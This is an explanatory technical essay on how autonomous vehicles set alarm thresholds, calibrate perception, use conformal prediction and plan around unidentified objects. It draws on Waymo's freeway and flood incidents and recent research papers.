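Waymo says that its vehicles outperform comparable human drivers and greatly reduce crashes that cause injuries. It also points out that nobody was hurt in the US 101 incidents and that it reported no collisions in the closed-lane events. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* partly supports the broader safety claim. It reports that Waymo's vehicles cause few serious injuries and that their crash rate per mile is falling, although the number of accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew.

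The DMV's objection concerns one recurring situation, so a good average record doesn't answer it. Suppose a fleet makes 500,000 trips a week, one trip in 10,000 meets an unusual closure, and the vehicles enter a tenth of these closures. There would be five incursions a week, even though 99.999% of trips would have none. These incursions put road workers at risk, because they rely on the closure to keep traffic out and gain nothing from the fleet's good record elsewhere.

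The absence of injuries is also weaker evidence than it seems. If 20 independent incursions caused no injury, the chance of injury per incursion could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Incursions by the same fleet also aren't fully independent, because cars with the same software are more likely than human drivers to make the same mistake. Three robotaxis with the same software entered the same closure near Burlingame.

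NHTSA has raised similar concerns about other scenes that a vehicle must interpret correctly, including emergency scenes around the time of the Zoox smoke recall. A vehicle can easily detect a school bus, but flashing red lights on the bus change what the vehicle must do. In November, NHTSA began examining whether an earlier software update had failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with their red lights flashing. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

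If Waymo's comparison with human drivers also holds on freeways, a ban could cause some injuries by moving passengers into cars with human drivers. But Waymo had offered freeway rides for only about a year, with a long interruption, and its record on surface streets may be weak evidence of how its cars handle freeway construction zones. The California restriction is also narrow, since Waymo can still carry passengers on surface streets, where it makes more than half a million trips a week across its markets, and plans to keep testing on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. The June correction did not prevent the November incursions, so the DMV had good reason to demand evidence about construction zones specifically before letting driverless cars return to freeways.

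## Setting the threshold for an alarm

Engineers have to choose the score at which the vehicle reacts, whether the monitor measures fog, an unfamiliar shape or the meaning of a row of cones. The vehicle will brake for shadows if the threshold is too low and can drive into a ladder in the road if it is too high, so engineers start by considering how serious each mistake would be.

### Weighing a miss against a needless response

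Suppose the system estimates a probability $p$ that there is a hazard ahead. Driving on costs $C_{\text{miss}}$ if the hazard is real, and responding costs $C_{\text{false}}$ if it isn't. Assume for simplicity that the right decision costs nothing. The expected cost is then $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$ for driving on and $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$ for responding, so responding is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

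If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless response, the threshold is a 1/1,001 probability that the hazard is real, or about 0.1%. A vehicle that follows this rule will slow down for many things that are almost certainly harmless.

The rule works only if $p$ is roughly right. Suppose the true probability is 1% but the system estimates 0.01%. If a needless response counts as one unit of loss, the system calculates an expected loss of 0.1 for driving on and about 1 for responding, so it drives on. The actual expected loss from driving on is 10. An estimate of 10% would also have been wrong, but the system would still have correctly responded. Underestimating $p$ is therefore more dangerous than overestimating it when a miss is much worse than a needless response.

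*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) applies the same rule to the boxes that a camera detector draws. An engineer chooses $\lambda$, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed object, and the software keeps a box if the probability that it contains a real object is at least $1/(1+\lambda)$. A $\lambda$ of 10 gives a threshold of 9.1%.

Engineers more often pick the threshold with the highest F1 score on a validation set. By the same formula, that threshold corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 1.8 for Taylor and colleagues' detector, which means a missed object counts as less than twice as bad as a false alarm. Few people would choose that ratio if the missed object were a pedestrian.

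A likelihood ratio also needs a threshold, and the right one depends on how rare obstacles are. If a share $\pi$ of road segments contain an obstacle, the cost rule becomes

$$\text{LR} > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{miss}}} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

Shoeb and colleagues use a threshold of 1 in their segment-based method, LR. They deliberately ignore how rare obstacles are because they don't want prior knowledge to bias a safety decision. But a threshold of 1 is right only in some cases, such as when missing an obstacle is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and one segment in 1,000 contains an obstacle. If only one segment in 100,000 contained an obstacle and a miss were still 1,000 times as bad, the threshold would need to be about 100.

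### Calibration on familiar and unfamiliar data

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. Of all the scenes to which it assigns a 1% chance of a hazard, about 1% should contain one. Neural networks are often overconfident, and the simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

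Engineers choose the $T$ that best fits the probabilities to labelled images left out of training. A value above 1 lowers the model's confidence without changing which class is most probable.

The ladder from the earlier example had logits of (4, 1, 0) and a 94% score for "barrier". With a $T$ of 2, that score falls to 74%, but so does the score for the real barrier in that example, because its logits had the same gaps. If the calibration images contain real barriers and no ladders, and the 94% scores are right 94% of the time, engineers will leave $T$ at 1. The model is then well calibrated on familiar objects but still gives the ladder a 94% score for "barrier".

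Weather can worsen calibration even for known classes. Hodge and colleagues call this covariate shift, in which the images come from a different distribution but the correct labels follow the same rules. Their example is a camera model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. Taylor and colleagues measured the effect on a model trained on BDD100K. On validation images from the same dataset, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was only 0.11 percentage points. On foggy images from another dataset, DAWN, 17% of the boxes with predicted probabilities near 9.1% were real. With a $\lambda$ of 10, the software would discard a box just below the 9.1% threshold. At the observed frequency of 17%, discarding it has an expected loss of about 1.7, compared with about 0.8 for keeping it.

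The best threshold also depends on image quality. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) degraded photographs of people in 17 ways and ran the same person detector on all of them. The threshold with the highest F1 was about 0.27 for clean images and 0.05 for heavily pixelated ones. They then trained a small network to estimate, from a single image, how recall and false alarms would vary with the threshold. Choosing thresholds this way raised the average F1 from 64.1% to 66.0%, close to the 66.2% achieved with the best fixed threshold for each condition.

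Adjusting the threshold further would therefore help little, because it can't recover details that the degradation has removed. The test used general photographs and mostly the same artificial degradations as the training, so fog on a real road might be harder to handle.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can set a threshold without assuming that the model's probabilities are accurate. It calculates the threshold from the model's scores on labelled examples. This guarantees a limit on the average error rate for new cases if they are exchangeable with the examples, as they are when both are drawn independently from the same distribution.

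Take 19 obstacles from recorded drives, with alarm scores that start at 0.08, 0.21 and 0.34 and rise from there. The goal is to catch at least 90% of new obstacles. With $n$ examples and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, the standard rule, which *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) also uses as its starting point, is to calculate

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 20 \times 0.9 \rceil = 18$$

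The threshold is the 18th highest of the 19 scores, which is 0.21.

To see why this works, add the next obstacle to the other 19. If all 20 are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the new score has the same chance of landing in each of the 20 places. The threshold misses it only if it lands in one of the two lowest, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. The guarantee is therefore

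$$P(\text{new score} \geq \text{threshold}) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

This probability is an average over both the new obstacle and the choice of the 19 examples. An unlucky set of examples can give a worse threshold, and with only 19 there is an 8% chance that the true catch rate is below 80%.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests how reliably a threshold set from examples achieves its target, using vehicle movements from the nuScenes driving dataset. The researchers predicted where each vehicle would be in six seconds if it kept its speed and heading, then used 1,000 examples to set the radius of a circle that should contain its true position 90% of the time. When they repeated this with many sets of examples, the circles contained the true position 90.1% of the time on average, but only 55% of the sets produced a circle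 that achieved at least 90%. Increasing the radius from 24.0 to 26.8 metres raised nearly all of them to that level.

Conformal risk control extends the method to an average loss, such as the share of objects that a detector misses in each image. If $\hat{R}(\tau)$ is the average loss on $n$ example images at threshold $\tau$, engineers choose the highest threshold for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \leq \alpha$$

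With 99 images and a limit of 20%, a threshold that misses 19.6% of the objects just fails, because the left side of the inequality is 20.4%. A threshold that misses 17% passes, with 17.8%. Passing guarantees that the expected share of missed objects in a new, exchangeable image is at most 20%, though the share in any single image can be much higher.

The guarantee covers only objects that people labelled in the example images. If they labelled cars and pedestrians but not ladders, a missed ladder doesn't count as a miss. Lowering the threshold can't recover an object that the detector never draws a box around. Taylor and colleagues could not guarantee a miss rate below 11–18%, because their detector failed to find that share of objects at any usable threshold.

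### When new scenes break the guarantee

Taylor and colleagues tested risk control with a limit of 20% missed objects. On BDD100K, a threshold set on clear days missed 28–36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds for night kept misses within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for any planner to use. On DAWN, separate thresholds for fog, rain, sand and snow kept misses just under 20%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. A single threshold for all four conditions missed 25.1% of objects in fog.

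The vehicle would also have to recognize the weather to know which threshold to use, but Taylor and colleagues' camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog. Their paper is a preprint, and they have left part of the evaluation for later.

The guarantee can hold even in a scene that looks new. In *A Unified Perspective*, examples from Boston worked almost as well in Singapore, because the prediction error depended on how vehicles moved, not on the city. But examples of vehicles driving straight gave a circle that contained only 66.9% of turning vehicles, short of the 90% target. Methods that allow for such a change brought the average back to 90% by enlarging the circle's radius from 20 metres to between 30 and 37. Engineers had to specify in advance how large a change to allow for, which is hard for a scene that nobody has anticipated.

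The guarantee applies to average risk, so it can also hide failures within one dataset. In *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026), the standard method exceeded its risk limit on rare groups of Cityscapes images in which things other than road filled much of the view. Those images were too few to affect the average much. Calibrating each group separately largely fixed this, but it requires enough examples of each group and does not cover a truly unfamiliar scene, which belongs to none of them.

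In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) try to prepare for changes in how pedestrians and drivers behave, using a generative model and a more cautious form of conformal prediction. They report safe behaviour under several changes, but only in a simulator.

A vehicle could also use conformal prediction to keep more than one possible label for an object. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes a controller, tested on aircraft taxiing, that permits an action only if it is safe for every possibility in the conformal set. If the set for the ladder were "barrier or motorcycle", the vehicle would need a path that was safe for both. That path might well avoid the ladder too, but the formal guarantee would not apply, because the model has no label for a ladder and so can't include one in the set.

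### False alarms per hour

A vehicle that processes ten frames a second processes 36,000 an hour. If 0.1% of clear frames cause a false alarm, the monitor raises 36 false alarms an hour. If a real hazard appeared once every ten hours and the monitor always detected it, there would still be about 360 false alarms for every real one.

Whether this many false alarms is acceptable depends on how the vehicle responds to them. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless response, 360 false alarms do less harm than one miss, so the cost rule would accept them. That might make sense if the vehicle only lifts off the accelerator briefly, but not if it brakes hard, because passengers would not tolerate hard braking 36 times an hour and it can cause a rear-end collision.

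False alarms per hour are more useful than a rate per frame to people designing a planner, but researchers report them less often. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) reports an hourly rate for roadworks, where an object detector by itself raised 12.3 false alarms an hour. The system's estimate of when the vehicle entered the work zone was also off by an average of 4.7 seconds, or 137 metres at 65 mph.

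Another useful measure is precision at a given recall. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests monitors that predict when a planned path will lead to a collision. When set to catch 70% of the dangerous plans, the most elaborate monitor had a precision of 37–43% across four planners, so more than half of its alarms were false.

Small error rates also add up over a trip. If each frame has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a minute is 45% at 10 frames per second. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that limits the chance of any false alarm over a whole episode. The monitor accumulates evidence that a learned safety condition no longer holds, and raises an alarm when the evidence is strong enough. Engineers can require stronger evidence early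 in the episode, but the monitor may then respond later to a real problem.

### Waiting for several frames

Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring three positive checks in a row before the system raises an alarm. If each check has a 0.001 chance of a false positive and errors are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.001³, or one in a billion. At ten checks a second, the false alarm rate would drop from 36 an hour to one in roughly 28,000 hours.

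Real errors are seldom independent, because a shadow that looks like a ladder in one frame probably still looks like one a tenth of a second later. Suppose each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. At the same overall error rate, the 36 false frames an hour then form about 3.6 episodes, averaging ten frames each. Since 81% of these episodes last at least three frames, the rule still lets through about 2.9 false alarms an hour.

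The vehicle also gets closer to the object during the wait. The third frame comes 0.2 seconds after the first, in which time the vehicle travels 5.8 metres at 65 mph, or 2.2 metres at 25 mph. That delay is short compared with the one-second suppression period in Uber's software, but it can grow if the detector sometimes misses the object. If the detector has an independent 60% chance of detecting a distant ladder in each frame, three detections in a row take nine frames on average. The vehicle travels 23 metres between the first and ninth frames at 65 mph.

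Yu and colleagues tested the effect on their monitor of mismatches between a driving model's stated reasoning and its path. They used a small AI model, Qwen3.5-4B, as the judge and had 92 plans with enough earlier frames, of which 25 were real mismatches. The counts below follow from their published rates:

| Flags required | Mismatches caught (of 25) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
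| One | 22 | 16 | 58% |
| Two in a row | 15 | 2 | 88% |
| Three in a row | 11 | 2 | 85% |

Requiring a second flag before raising an alarm removed most of the false alarms but also made the monitor miss seven real mismatches. Requiring a third made it miss four more and removed no more false alarms, as one would expect if the remaining errors persisted from frame to frame. The numbers are small, but they suggest that waiting longer can make a monitor worse.

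A sliding window tolerates an occasional missed frame. If each frame has a 60% chance of a detection, the chance of at least three detections in five frames is 68%, compared with 39% for three in a row within those five frames. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) counts bad steps in a recent window to help decide when a vehicle should switch to a more conservative controller.

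The monitor can also calculate each score from several frames, instead of counting separate alarms. *TRIM* (2026) does this with the internal activity of a 3D object detector. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the detector's failures, using eight frames instead of one lowered the false alarm rate from 83% to 77%, which is still far too high. Even the best version of the monitor had a false alarm rate of 24% when it caught only half of the failures.

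### Thresholds for slowing and stopping

A vehicle can slow down for a possible hazard instead of ignoring it or stopping. In this invented example, driving into a hazard at full speed carries a penalty of 1,000. Slowing down always adds a penalty of 1 and reduces the penalty for a real hazard to 200. Stopping always adds a penalty of 20 and avoids the hazard completely.

| Probability of a hazard | Drive on | Slow down | Stop |
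|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 1.1 | 20 |
| 1% | 10 | 3 | 20 |
| 20% | 200 | 41 | 20 |

Slowing has the lowest expected loss when the probability is between 0.125% and 9.5%, and stopping has the lowest above 9.5%. The range is wide because slowing causes little disruption and still prevents most of the harm. Slowing also gives the sensors more time, so the probability may have moved well above or below the range by the time the vehicle has to decide whether to stop. The thresholds should change with the location, since stopping is much worse in a fast motorway lane than on a quiet street.

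If the risk score fluctuates around a single threshold, the vehicle will keep slowing down and speeding up. Designers prevent this with hysteresis, which means using a higher threshold to enter the cautious state than to leave it. If the vehicle slows when its risk score rises above 0.6 and resumes normal speed only when the score falls below 0.4, a score that alternates between 0.48 and 0.53 has no effect on its state.

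Cheng, Zhou and colleagues tested hysteresis in the CARLA simulator (*LSRE*, 2025). They trained a small classifier to imitate a vision-language model's judgements about emergency vehicles, construction zones and school buses. During 30 minutes of normal driving, the classifier wrongly classified 8.29% of frames as unsafe. Hysteresis cut this to 0.98%. At ten frames a second, that is a drop from about 1,490 frames to 176.

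That is a large improvement, but it still means about 35 seconds of false alarms per hour. Cheng and colleagues do not report how many separate alarms these frames formed, or how much the filter delayed real alarms.

Hysteresis can also be dangerous if the score falls while the hazard is still present. A ladder briefly hidden behind another car is still in the road, just as the police officer was still directing traffic when the Waymo vehicle lost sight of the officer. The vehicle should therefore leave the cautious state only when it has evidence that the hazard is gone, and a few frames without a detection may not be enough.

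### Rewriting a condition to tolerate errors

Engineers can also change the condition that the alarm depends on. In *Safer Than Perception*, Fränzle and Hein (2024) consider conditions that permit a risky manoeuvre, such as swerving into the oncoming lane to avoid an obstacle. They look for an alternative that would give the same answer with perfect perception but is less sensitive to perception errors.

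In one example, the vehicle checks an area of 15 grid cells for a flat obstacle. Obstacles that cover fewer than six cells don't matter, because the vehicle can drive over them or pass them within the lane. The original condition is that at least one cell contains a flat obstacle. Since every relevant obstacle covers at least six cells, requiring any number from two to six would catch the same relevant obstacles if perception were perfect.

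With imperfect perception, the results are very different. Fränzle and Hein assume that the classifier detects 85% of the occupied cells and wrongly marks 20% of the empty ones. For an obstacle that covers exactly six cells, the probabilities are:

| Cells required | False alarm with no obstacle | Detection of one obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 95.4% |
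| 6 | 6.1% | 83.4% |

The original condition would almost always report an obstacle on an empty road. Requiring six cells cuts false alarms by a factor of about 16 and keeps detection close to the 85% for a single cell. Requiring five may be a better compromise if missing an obstacle is worse than making an unnecessary manoeuvre. Fränzle and Hein propose finding the best condition automatically by maximising detection within a set limit on false alarms, but had not yet tested this experimentally.

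The gain depends on errors in different cells being independent and on objects covering a minimum number of cells. A patch of glare or a reflection covering several cells would violate the first assumption. If all 15 cells were always right or wrong together, the false alarm rate would be 20% however many cells the condition required. The second assumption would fail if, for example, a ladder covered only four cells. The six-cell condition would then detect it about 51% of the time, and only when at least two of the cells around it gave false readings. Engineers who know less about the objects a vehicle may meet can therefore require fewer cells.

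### The rule of three

Testing has to show that the chosen threshold works, and a test without failures proves less than it seems to. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent encounters is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

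If a vehicle detects obstacles in all 300 encounters, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its true miss rate at about 1%, with 95% confidence. A single miss in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 0.1%, engineers need 3,000 encounters without a miss.

The encounters must also be independent and representative. Three hundred frames of one ladder are closer to one encounter than to 300. *Collision Risk Estimation* therefore resamples whole scenes instead of frames to calculate confidence intervals. Its main test uses the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes, which last about 20 seconds each, or 50 minutes in total. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms in that time, the true rate could be as high as 3.6 an hour.

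A large fleet can collect data much faster. If each vehicle met an unfamiliar object once every 1,000 hours, Waymo's 4,488 driverless vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would have 3,000 encounters in about 67 days. If a software update affected detection during that period, the earlier encounters could be weak evidence about the new version. Engineers would also have to find the misses. As Taylor and colleagues point out, a miss leaves no trace while the vehicle is driving, so a log of the software's detections could contain 3,000 successes and no record of the ladders it missed.

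## Planning around an object the system cannot identify

Suppose the score for the ladder crosses its threshold and the software flags an unknown object in the vehicle's lane. The planner still has to choose a path and a speed, and it normally gets much of what it needs from the object's class. The label "pedestrian" implies a rough size, a top speed and a collision to avoid at almost any cost. "Unknown object" implies none of these, so the planner has to work from measurements and assumptions:

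| Property | What the sensors can measure | Cautious assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance and direction of the nearest surface | The object is as close as the measurement error allows |
| Size | The side facing the vehicle | The object extends beyond the visible part |
| Motion | Speed so far, if the tracker has kept the history | The object may start to move |
| Whether the vehicle can drive over it | Height above the road, at short range | It can't |
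| Harm of hitting it | Very little | The worst outcome that is still plausible |

It is especially hard to judge whether a vehicle can safely pass over an unidentified object. A car with 15 centimetres of clearance could pass over an object 10 centimetres high if its wheels missed it, but at 100 metres the software may not be able to measure height that precisely. Even an accurate height wouldn't be enough, since a ladder that fits beneath a lorry could still flip up and hit the underside.

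The planner can estimate the harm of hitting the object by weighting each plausible explanation by its probability. Suppose the object has a 70% chance of being a cardboard box, a 29% chance of being a metal part and a 1% chance of being a person lying in the road, and the penalties for hitting them are 1, 100 and 10,000. The expected penalty is 0.7 + 29 + 100, or about 130. The possibility of a person accounts for more than three quarters of that total, despite being the least likely. A planner that used only the most probable class would calculate a penalty of 1.

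### Room for possible movement

*Time-Varying Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety in Unmapped and Dynamic Environments* (2024) describes a robot controller that needs no classes. It assumes that every detected point may move in any direction at up to a maximum speed $\bar{v}$, and keeps the robot out of every position the point could reach during the next few updates. For an object of radius $r_0$, the region to avoid after $t$ seconds has a radius of

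$$r(t) = r_0 + \bar{v}\,t$$

If an object has a radius of half a metre and can't move, the region it could occupy is one metre wide, and a vehicle can steer around it. If the object might walk at 2 m/s, the region is 13 metres wide after three seconds, which is more than three motorway lanes. Assuming that an unidentified object might walk helps protect pedestrians, but it would also make the vehicle treat the whole road as blocked when the object is a ladder.

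A planner can keep the region small by looking only half a second ahead and measuring again, which adds one metre to the radius instead of six. But this is safe only if the vehicle can still stop or swerve after the new measurement, and at motorway speed it may not be able to.

Another option is to accept some risk. *Interaction-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Modal Obstacle Uncertainty Predictions* (2022) gives the planner a safety setting that enlarges or shrinks the area an obstacle might occupy. In one example, another vehicle has three possible manoeuvres with probabilities of 14%, 60% and 26%. Roughly speaking, the planner can leave out the first manoeuvre if it is allowed to ignore 15% of the probability, but has to avoid all three if the limit is 10%. This approach is harder to apply to an unknown object, because prediction usually bases such probabilities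 on the object's class.

### Hypothetical objects in unseen space

The planner also has to allow for objects that no sensor can detect yet, such as a ladder beyond a bend. It can do this by assuming that there is an object at the edge of the visible space. *RAPTOR* (2020), a planner for fast drones, assumes that an obstacle stands just beyond the point where the drone's view of its path ends. The drone must be able to stop before reaching that obstacle without exceeding its acceleration limit. If it can't, the planner changes the path so that the drone sees the hidden space sooner. A car approaching a bend could similarly slow down or move to the side of its lane with the better view.

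A hypothetical object may also move, so the robot controller described above shrinks the area it treats as free by the same margin it adds around detected points. If a pedestrian might step out from behind a parked van at 2 m/s, the 3 metres of visible road nearest the van could be occupied within 1.5 seconds.

Assuming that unseen space is free lets a robot travel faster, but the robot must then correct its plan quickly. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) tests this with a drone that had to fly around a large obstacle with a second one hidden behind it. A version that recalculated its safe region after detecting the second obstacle avoided it in all ten trials, while one that kept its original map consistently hit it. Recalculating took up to two seconds, in which a car at 30 m/s would travel 60 metres.

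Other traffic can provide evidence that hidden space is clear. *Lane level context and hidden space characterization for autonomous driving* (2021) marks the area directly ahead of a detected vehicle as a safety area, because drivers need that space to be clear. If a robotaxi can see an approaching van but not the road just ahead of the van, the planner can treat that stretch of road as probably free. The evidence is weaker for ruling out a ladder on the road, because the van's driver may not have noticed it.

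### How early the vehicle must flag the object

The stopping distance from the Perception Simplex calculation, with a delay of $L$ and a deceleration of $a$, is

$$d = vL + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 30 m/s (67 mph), a half-second delay uses up 15 metres. Hard braking at 6 m/s² then takes another 75 metres, for a total of 90. Moderate braking at 3 m/s² takes 150 metres, for a total of 165. The distance falls quickly at lower speeds:

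| Speed | Braking at 6 m/s² | Braking at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (22 mph) | 13 m | 22 m |
| 20 m/s (45 mph) | 43 m | 77 m |
| 30 m/s (67 mph) | 90 m | 165 m |

If the software flags the ladder at 150 metres, a vehicle travelling at 30 m/s has 60 metres, or two seconds, before it must brake hard to stop in time. Moderate braking, even if it began immediately, would not stop the vehicle in time, and it would hit the ladder at about 21 mph. The time available to confirm a doubtful detection therefore depends on how hard the vehicle is allowed to brake, but hard braking may not be possible on a wet road.

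Sensor range also limits speed. With a range of 75 metres, like that of the main lidar in Waymo's dataset, a vehicle could stop in time for a sufficiently tall object at up to 61 mph with hard braking or 44 mph with moderate braking. Driving faster would require another sensor with a longer range.

A safety zone designed for a slow robot may be too short for a car. *G2-Nav* (2026) treats any lidar point not matched to a known object as an immediate threat if the robot would reach it within 1.5 seconds along its path. A car that brakes hard after a half-second delay can stop within that zone only at speeds up to 12 m/s (27 mph). At 30 m/s, the zone would have to cover three seconds of travel. Lengthening the zone would probably trigger it more often, and it already activated about three times an hour on recorded data and about 20 times an hour on a robot moving autonomously.

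### Slowing, changing lane and stopping

Slowing slightly while the system decides what to do can preserve the option to stop. Suppose a vehicle travelling at 30 m/s detects something 165 metres ahead and needs 2.5 seconds to decide. If it keeps its speed, it will be 90 metres away when it decides, with just enough room for a hard stop. If it starts braking gently at 1.5 m/s² after a half-second delay, it will be 93 metres away and travelling at 27 m/s. A hard stop, including another half-second delay, then takes 74 metres, leaving 19 to spare.

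Changing lane avoids the object without stopping. If the vehicle accelerates sideways at $a_y$ for half the manoeuvre and decelerates sideways for the other half, moving across by a width $w$ takes

$$t = 2\sqrt{\frac{w}{a_y}}$$

Changing into the next lane takes 2.6 seconds if the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the vehicle accelerates sideways at 2 m/s². With the half-second delay, the vehicle covers 94 metres at 30 m/s, about the same as in a hard stop and much less than in a moderate one. At 15 m/s, changing lane takes 47 metres, while a hard stop takes only 26. Steering is therefore more useful on a motorway than on a city street, as long as the next lane is free. If the software can't confirm that it is free, a vehicle that swerves to avoid a ladder may hit a motorcycle.

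Stopping avoids the object without needing another lane, but it leaves the vehicle stationary in traffic. A planner can keep the option to stop while it looks for a better one. *REFINE* (2022) checks a braking manoeuvre along with each new path. If it can't find another safe path within the time allowed, it carries out the manoeuvre it has already checked.

### Zones where a missed object matters

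A vehicle can't brake for every perception error. Missing a parked car on the other side of a barrier doesn't make its plan less safe, but missing a ladder in its lane may lead to a collision.

Topan, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation*, calculate where a missed object could be dangerous. They use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for finding every situation from which two moving things could collide within a set time $T$. In the worst case, the vehicle and the object both move towards a collision. If $d$ is the gap between them, the smallest gap they could reach from a starting situation $x$ is

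$$V(x) = \min_{\text{vehicle, object}}\ \min_{0 \le t \le T} d(x(t))$$

The object is in the safety zone if $V$ is zero or less. Suppose it is 10 metres to the side of the vehicle's path and can move at 3 m/s. In three seconds, the object could move 9 metres towards the path and the vehicle could move 4 metres towards the object. Together they could cover 13 metres, which is more than the 10 metres separating them, so the object is in the zone. Engineers can calculate $V$ in advance, so the software only has to look up a stored value.

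Topan and colleagues designed the zones to evaluate detectors, counting a missed object inside a zone more heavily than one outside it. They report that the method, tested with an existing detector from the nuScenes leaderboard, captured safety-critical errors better than a baseline did. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) also penalises misses in zones where a collision is possible and accounts for how long the system needs to detect each object.

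The worst-case assumption makes the zones larger than necessary, as the same research group acknowledges in *Refining Obstacle Perception Safety Zones via Maneuver-Based Decomposition*. The group shrinks them by using the vehicle's planned manoeuvre. If the vehicle in the example keeps to its lane, only the object's 9 metres of movement count, and an object 10 metres away is outside the zone. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) describes a related method by Lyssenko and colleagues, which uses a map to restrict the vehicle's movement to its lane. For an unknown object, the zone still depends on the top speed engineers assume.

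### Comparing the perceived scene with an alternative

*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to estimate how much a perception error adds to the danger of the current plan. A separate monitor first detects the error, for example because radar tracks an obstacle that the camera missed. Software then creates alternative versions of the scene that include the obstacle. If radar gives the obstacle's position and speed but not its class, the alternatives can cover several classes.

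The risk estimator predicts many possible futures for both the perceived scene and the alternatives, and gives each future a cost that rises with danger. Let $A$ be a cost from the perceived scene and $B$ a cost from an alternative. The threshold $c_p$ is the cost that a share $p$ of the perceived futures do not exceed. The added risk is

$$R(p) = P(B > c_p \mid A \leq c_p)$$

The estimator raises an alarm if it is confident that $R$ exceeds a limit, set to 0.9 in the tests. Because the threshold comes from the perceived scene, a danger that the vehicle has already recognised doesn't cause an alarm. For example, suppose a car cuts in front while the software underestimates the speed of a distant cyclist. The perceived scene already includes the car, and the error about the cyclist adds little danger.

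Antonante and colleagues designed 100 scenarios in the NuPlan simulator, with errors such as missed obstacles, phantom obstacles and wrong speeds. The vehicle crashed in 24 of them. They compared their estimator with Topan and colleagues' reachability method and with a simple estimate of collision probability. These counts follow from the published rates:

| Method | Crashes predicted (of 24) | False alarms (of 76) | Median warning |
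|---|---|---|---|
| Added risk, $p$ = 0.99 | 22 | 5 | 3.0 s |
| Added risk, $p$ = 0.90 | 23 | 19 | 3.6 s |
| Collision probability, limit 0.99 | 22 | 57 | 3.5 s |
| Reachability | 23 | 71 | 5.8 s |

The first two rows use a cost based on the distance between road users, adjusted for their relative speed and direction. With time to collision as the cost and a $p$ of 0.99, the estimator predicted only 19 crashes, also with five false alarms.

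Reachability gave the longest warning, but it raised an alarm in 94 of the 100 scenarios, so a vehicle that braked for each alarm would hardly be usable. The comparison is uneven because the reachability method had no information about the perception error and had to assume the worst, while the added-risk estimator received a nearly correct version of the scene. The researchers built that version from the true positions and speeds, adding only small random errors, such as 0.2 metres in position. They leave the harder task of building alternative scenes from raw sensor data to future work. If no sensor or monitor detects the ladder, there is no alternative scene to compare.

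A median warning of 3.0 seconds is also barely enough on a motorway. A vehicle at 30 m/s covers 90 metres in that time, exactly the distance it needs for a hard stop. The estimator took 0.29 seconds on average, most of it spent predicting how other road users would move.

Another problem with the best row is that, with a $p$ of 0.99 and 1,000 samples, the published formula would never raise an alarm. To be 90% confident with that many samples, the formula adds a margin of 0.039 to $p$, so the threshold would have to be at least as high as 102.9% of the sampled costs, which is impossible. The software must handle this case differently, perhaps by using the highest sampled cost as the threshold. The formula would need about 15,000 samples for a $p$ of 0.99.

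The limit of 0.9 is poorly suited to objects with no known class. Suppose an unknown object is equally likely to be a post or a pedestrian about to cross. Only about half of the alternative futures would be dangerous, so $R$ would be near 0.5 and the estimator would not raise an alarm, even though a 50% chance of hitting a pedestrian justifies braking under the expected-cost rule. Engineers could lower the limit or test each possible class separately, but either change would cause more false alarms.

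### Waymo's flood recall

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, but kept driving. *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters* (Ferrell, 2026) reports that the flood swept it into a creek.

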